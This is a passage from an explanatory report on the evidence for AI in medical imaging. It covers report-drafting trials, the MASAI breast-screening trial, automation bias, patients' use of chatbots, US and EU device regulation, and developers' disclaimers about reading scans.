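The team also tested software that searched the drafts for a collapsed lung that needed urgent attention. They ran it in shadow mode, on live cases but with the alerts hidden from staff. Among 97,651 X-rays, radiologists' reports identified 33 such cases, and the software had flagged 24 of them (72.7%). Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 56% to 85%. These figures would not include a collapsed lung that the radiologists also missed.

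The system flagged several cases in which care had come late. An emergency department sent one patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung, then called the patient back six hours later. Another patient's care team noticed the condition only when the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray. An alert might have caught these human errors, but staff never saw the system's alerts, so the study could not measure how they would have responded.

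This is good evidence that drafts can save time in the hospital system where a model was trained, but it doesn't test the model at an unfamiliar hospital. The group has since studied 52,230 CT scans, again at one health system. Reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter, according to Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, a preview of a December 2025 conference talk.

### An adapted general model in three Chinese hospitals

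The closest thing to a trial of a general-purpose model used Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version on 384,208 chest X-rays from the Boston and Stanford collections and 11,156 from 27 Chinese hospitals.

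Fine-tuning Janus-Pro greatly improved its reports. On 300 X-rays from China, five radiologists gave the fine-tuned model's reports an average score of 3.22 out of 5, compared with 1.57 for the original model and 1.70 for GPT-4o.

The team then randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without the adapted model. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist checked the reports before release.

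| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per report | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |
| Report quality (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement with the reference report (out of 5) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The last row is the most important for safety. Both groups saw the same 296 patients, and the radiologists with AI diagnosed pneumonia in about 48 more of them. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI made junior radiologists more confident, so they changed "possible" findings to definite ones, but those diagnoses may not be more accurate. Either the unaided group missed many cases of pneumonia or the aided group diagnosed it in many people who did not have it, and we cannot tell which from the overall quality scores.

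The time saving is also less certain than its published confidence interval of 19 to 35 seconds suggests. That interval treats the 296 patients as the sample, but the trial randomly assigned only ten radiologists to each group, and some radiologists are faster than others. The trial also excluded poor-quality images and patients who had earlier X-rays for comparison, so its cases were simpler than those in a normal day's work.

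### Company results for drafting tools

Aidoc, a company that makes AI tools for radiology, released results for its purpose-built drafting tool First Read on 30 November 2026. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a review of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists, who did not know which reports involved First Read, found discrepancies that were likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with the tool and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

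That would mean 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports, a bigger benefit than the Northwestern team found. The two results may be compatible, because in a sample of 400 reports per group, rates of 3.3% and 4.8% would be about 13 and 19 discrepancies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

However, Aidoc describes its results as preliminary. They would be persuasive if cases had been randomly assigned to be read with or without First Read. If radiologists chose when to use it, they may have used it on simpler scans, or the better radiologists may have used it more. Also, a discrepancy is a disagreement between two radiologists, and the reviewer is not always right.

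Other studies rate unedited drafts. The Australian company Harrison.ai, in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), cites a study in which radiologists found 65.4% of its earlier model's drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of reports by radiologists. The gap was smaller, at 70.5% against 73.3%, in a larger chest X-ray study summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. Such ratings show how much correction a draft needs, but not whether a busy radiologist will make the corrections.

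### Randomised trials in breast screening

The evidence for AI in breast screening is much stronger. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a narrow AI tool called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

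With AI, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, while doing 44% less reading. False positives did not rise significantly.

A higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, designed this comparison to show that AI was not meaningfully worse. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is roughly 82 women against 93. The trial rules out a large increase in missed cancers but does not prove a decrease.

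Even the gain in detection took a very large trial to show. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that after the first 80,033 women, the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

It is unclear whether MASAI's results apply in other countries or where screening is organized differently. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, a prospective study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging such results with MASAI's, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

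The software has also changed since MASAI, which used Transpara version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%, so the upgrade improved scores only for cancers that radiologists were already finding.

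Trials also test how radiologists respond to AI triage, which simulations on old images cannot do. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation in which AI triage cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Radiologists in a real screening program might read differently if they knew that the AI had rated every remaining scan high-risk.

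Narrow tools don't always help. In a study of a lung-clot detector on more than 32,000 CT scans, 3% of the positive cases were found only by the AI and 12.5% only by the radiologist (AuntMinnie's *Large study finds benefit for AI in acute pulmonary embolism*). The tool would therefore help find more clots as a second reader, but more would be missed if it replaced the radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports that a University of Maryland team found that a detector for bleeding in the brain improved neither radiologists' accuracy nor their speed.

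No trial like MASAI appears to have tested GPT, Gemini or Claude on medical images in routine care. The Janus-Pro trial comes closest, but it tested a general model only after extensive medical fine-tuning, did not follow patients up to check for missed disease, and enrolled fewer than 300 patients.

### A distribution shift that appeared after installation

Google's breast-screening system shows why a good result on archived images is not enough. On 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, it found 54.1% of cancers, including ones that appeared up to 39 months later. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had found 43.7%. The AI wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women than the radiologists did.

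The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that this revealed a distribution shift and that the threshold for raising an alarm needed resetting. Archived cases from the same national health service had not been enough to set the threshold correctly. A hospital could not make the same correction to a general chat model that returned only a diagnosis.

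### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten mammograms with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion.

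| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder than the rest, so the suggestions may not explain all of the gap. But the gap is so large that it seriously weakens the assurance that a doctor will catch the model's mistakes. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The junior radiologists in the Janus-Pro trial, with one to three years of experience, were the kind of readers most at risk.

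Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. Because the study was observational, changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that compares doctors with and without AI after several years will overestimate the benefit of AI, because its doctors will have become worse at working without it.

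### Patients and clinicians who use chatbots

Nearly half of radiology reports reach the patient before the doctor who ordered the scan has looked at them, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), and some patients ask AI models to explain them. Others upload their scans. The Decoder describes this as increasingly common but gives no figures. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, but that number includes questions asked without an image.

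Doctors can do the same with a phone. Haupt and colleagues cited possible unsanctioned use as a reason to test commercial models that are not approved as medical devices. It is unknown how many doctors do this with patients' scans.

In 2024, Elon Musk invited users of X to upload medical scans to the chatbot Grok. *The New York Times* reported that Grok had mistaken a textbook case of tuberculosis for a herniated disc or a narrowed spinal canal. Doctors publicly identified the error, and no patient is known to have been harmed by it.

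The scarcity of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety. A patient who stays at home because a chatbot called an X-ray normal won't appear in a hospital's incident system, and a doctor who finds the disease later may never learn about the chatbot. Counting only known harms also misses any benefits, such as a correct warning that leads a patient to seek care sooner. To measure harms or benefits, researchers would have to recruit people before they consult a chatbot and follow them afterwards.

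### What US and EU regulators require

Regulators begin with a product's intended use, which is what its developer says it is for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software sold for analysing medical images as a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses images. A general chatbot whose developer disclaims diagnosis usually falls outside these rules. The FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine, so it does not stop a doctor from consulting such a chatbot.

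The European Union's Medical Device Regulation uses intended purpose in a similar way. Diagnostic software usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

| Topic | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | FDA authorisation covers only the stated use | The stated purpose determines the risk class and the checks required |
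| Testing | FDA guidance asks for test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients | The developer must supply a clinical evaluation |
| Later changes | Significant changes need a new FDA review, unless the FDA approved a plan for them in advance | The notified body must approve significant changes |
| After release | Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Companies must monitor the device, update its clinical evaluation and report serious incidents |

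Neither system generally requires a randomised trial like MASAI. Developers bring most imaging software to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Testing at outside hospitals is common, but it is often done retrospectively on stored images, which cannot reveal automation bias.

A predetermined change control plan, the FDA's term for an advance plan for changes, suits a company that wants to retrain its own model within set limits. It is less suited to a product built on a closed general model, because the product's maker does not control updates to that model.

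The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need a notified body's approval. They cover data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and the Act specifically requires that overseers be able to guard against automation bias. These duties do not yet apply to imaging devices in late 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

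The FDA has authorised imaging tools built on a foundation model. In January 2026, Aidoc announced clearance of a tool that looks for urgent findings on abdominal CT scans and moves patients who have them up the radiologist's queue. Imaging Technology News (2026) lists 11 newly cleared uses and three earlier ones. The tool relies on CARE, Aidoc's own foundation model. Aidoc had previously obtained clearance for a device built on the first version of CARE.

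These clearances cover only particular uses of CARE. A radiologist still reads every scan, so if CARE misses a finding, the patient only waits longer for that reading. The clearances are therefore no precedent for letting a general chat model diagnose whatever a user uploads.

First Read would cover much more, drafting text on more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). In June 2026 the FDA gave it Breakthrough Device Designation, which offers a company closer contact with reviewers and faster review. The designation covers four life-threatening findings. Imaging Technology News notes that the FDA has not cleared or approved the tool.

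### What developers say about medical images

OpenAI's September 2023 system card for GPT-4V reports that experts who tested the model found it sometimes read a medical image correctly and then gave a wrong answer to the same question. OpenAI concluded that this version was not fit for any medical function, including diagnosis.

Later documents are more permissive about health in general but still cautious about scans. OpenAI warns in its guide for software developers that its models are not suitable for interpreting specialised images such as CT scans. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

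Anthropic says in its developer documentation that Claude can analyse general medical images but is not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CT or MRI. Google prohibits developers from using Gemini in clinical practice under its 2025 terms. Harrison.ai, whose models are specifically for radiology, says that no country has cleared either of its two Harrison.Rad models for clinical use.

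A hospital that reads such statements knows it would be using the product against its developer's advice. The statements do little for patients, because a chatbot that accepts an X-ray and gives a fluent diagnosis encourages people to rely on it, despite its terms of use. The disclaimers also keep developers outside device regulation, so the most widely available models face the fewest medical requirements. A developer might reply that it cannot test a general product for every possible use, and that refusing all medical images would also block harmless requests, such as labelling the bones in a textbook X-ray.

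### The cost of waiting for trials

Waiting for better evidence also has a downside. Bai and colleagues cite 1.9 radiologists per million people in low-income countries, compared with 97.9 in high-income ones. Many patients in the poorest countries therefore have no radiologist to read their scans, and a mediocre AI reading may be better than none. Rich countries have delays too. DI Europe's *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation to Aidoc's AI Report Drafting Technology* mentions a study, cited by Aidoc, in which the time US outpatients waited for a reading more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. The trials that would provide better evidence are slow. MASAI, for example, had to follow women for two years after screening to count interval cancers.

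This argument is strongest where the AI only adds to what staff already do. Suppose that 50 patients at a clinic without a radiologist have fluid around the lungs, and that staff would recognise and treat 30 of them from symptoms alone. In the test by Haupt and colleagues, GPT-5.4 detected 42% of such cases, and at that rate it would detect 21 of the 50. If staff treat every patient that they or the model identify, they will treat at least 30 and perhaps many more. If they instead trust the model and send home everyone it classifies as normal, they will treat at most 21. The same model can therefore save lives or lead to deaths depending on how staff respond to it, which accuracy scores alone cannot predict.

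Hospitals with few radiologists tend to contribute few images to training data, so a model's accuracy there is especially uncertain. Checking it need not take years. A clinic could first run the model in shadow mode, without using its output in care, and have radiologists elsewhere read a few hundred of the same images. If the results were acceptable, a health service could introduce the model at its clinics in random order and compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. This would delay access no more than an ordinary gradual rollout.

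Tuberculosis screening is a case where a shortage of radiologists can justify using AI without abandoning evidence. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended narrow software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 and over. Health workers can confirm a suspected case with a laboratory test, so a false alarm need not lead to months of unnecessary treatment. There is no such standard check for a general chatbot that names any of hundreds of diseases, and a patient it wrongly reassures may never be tested.
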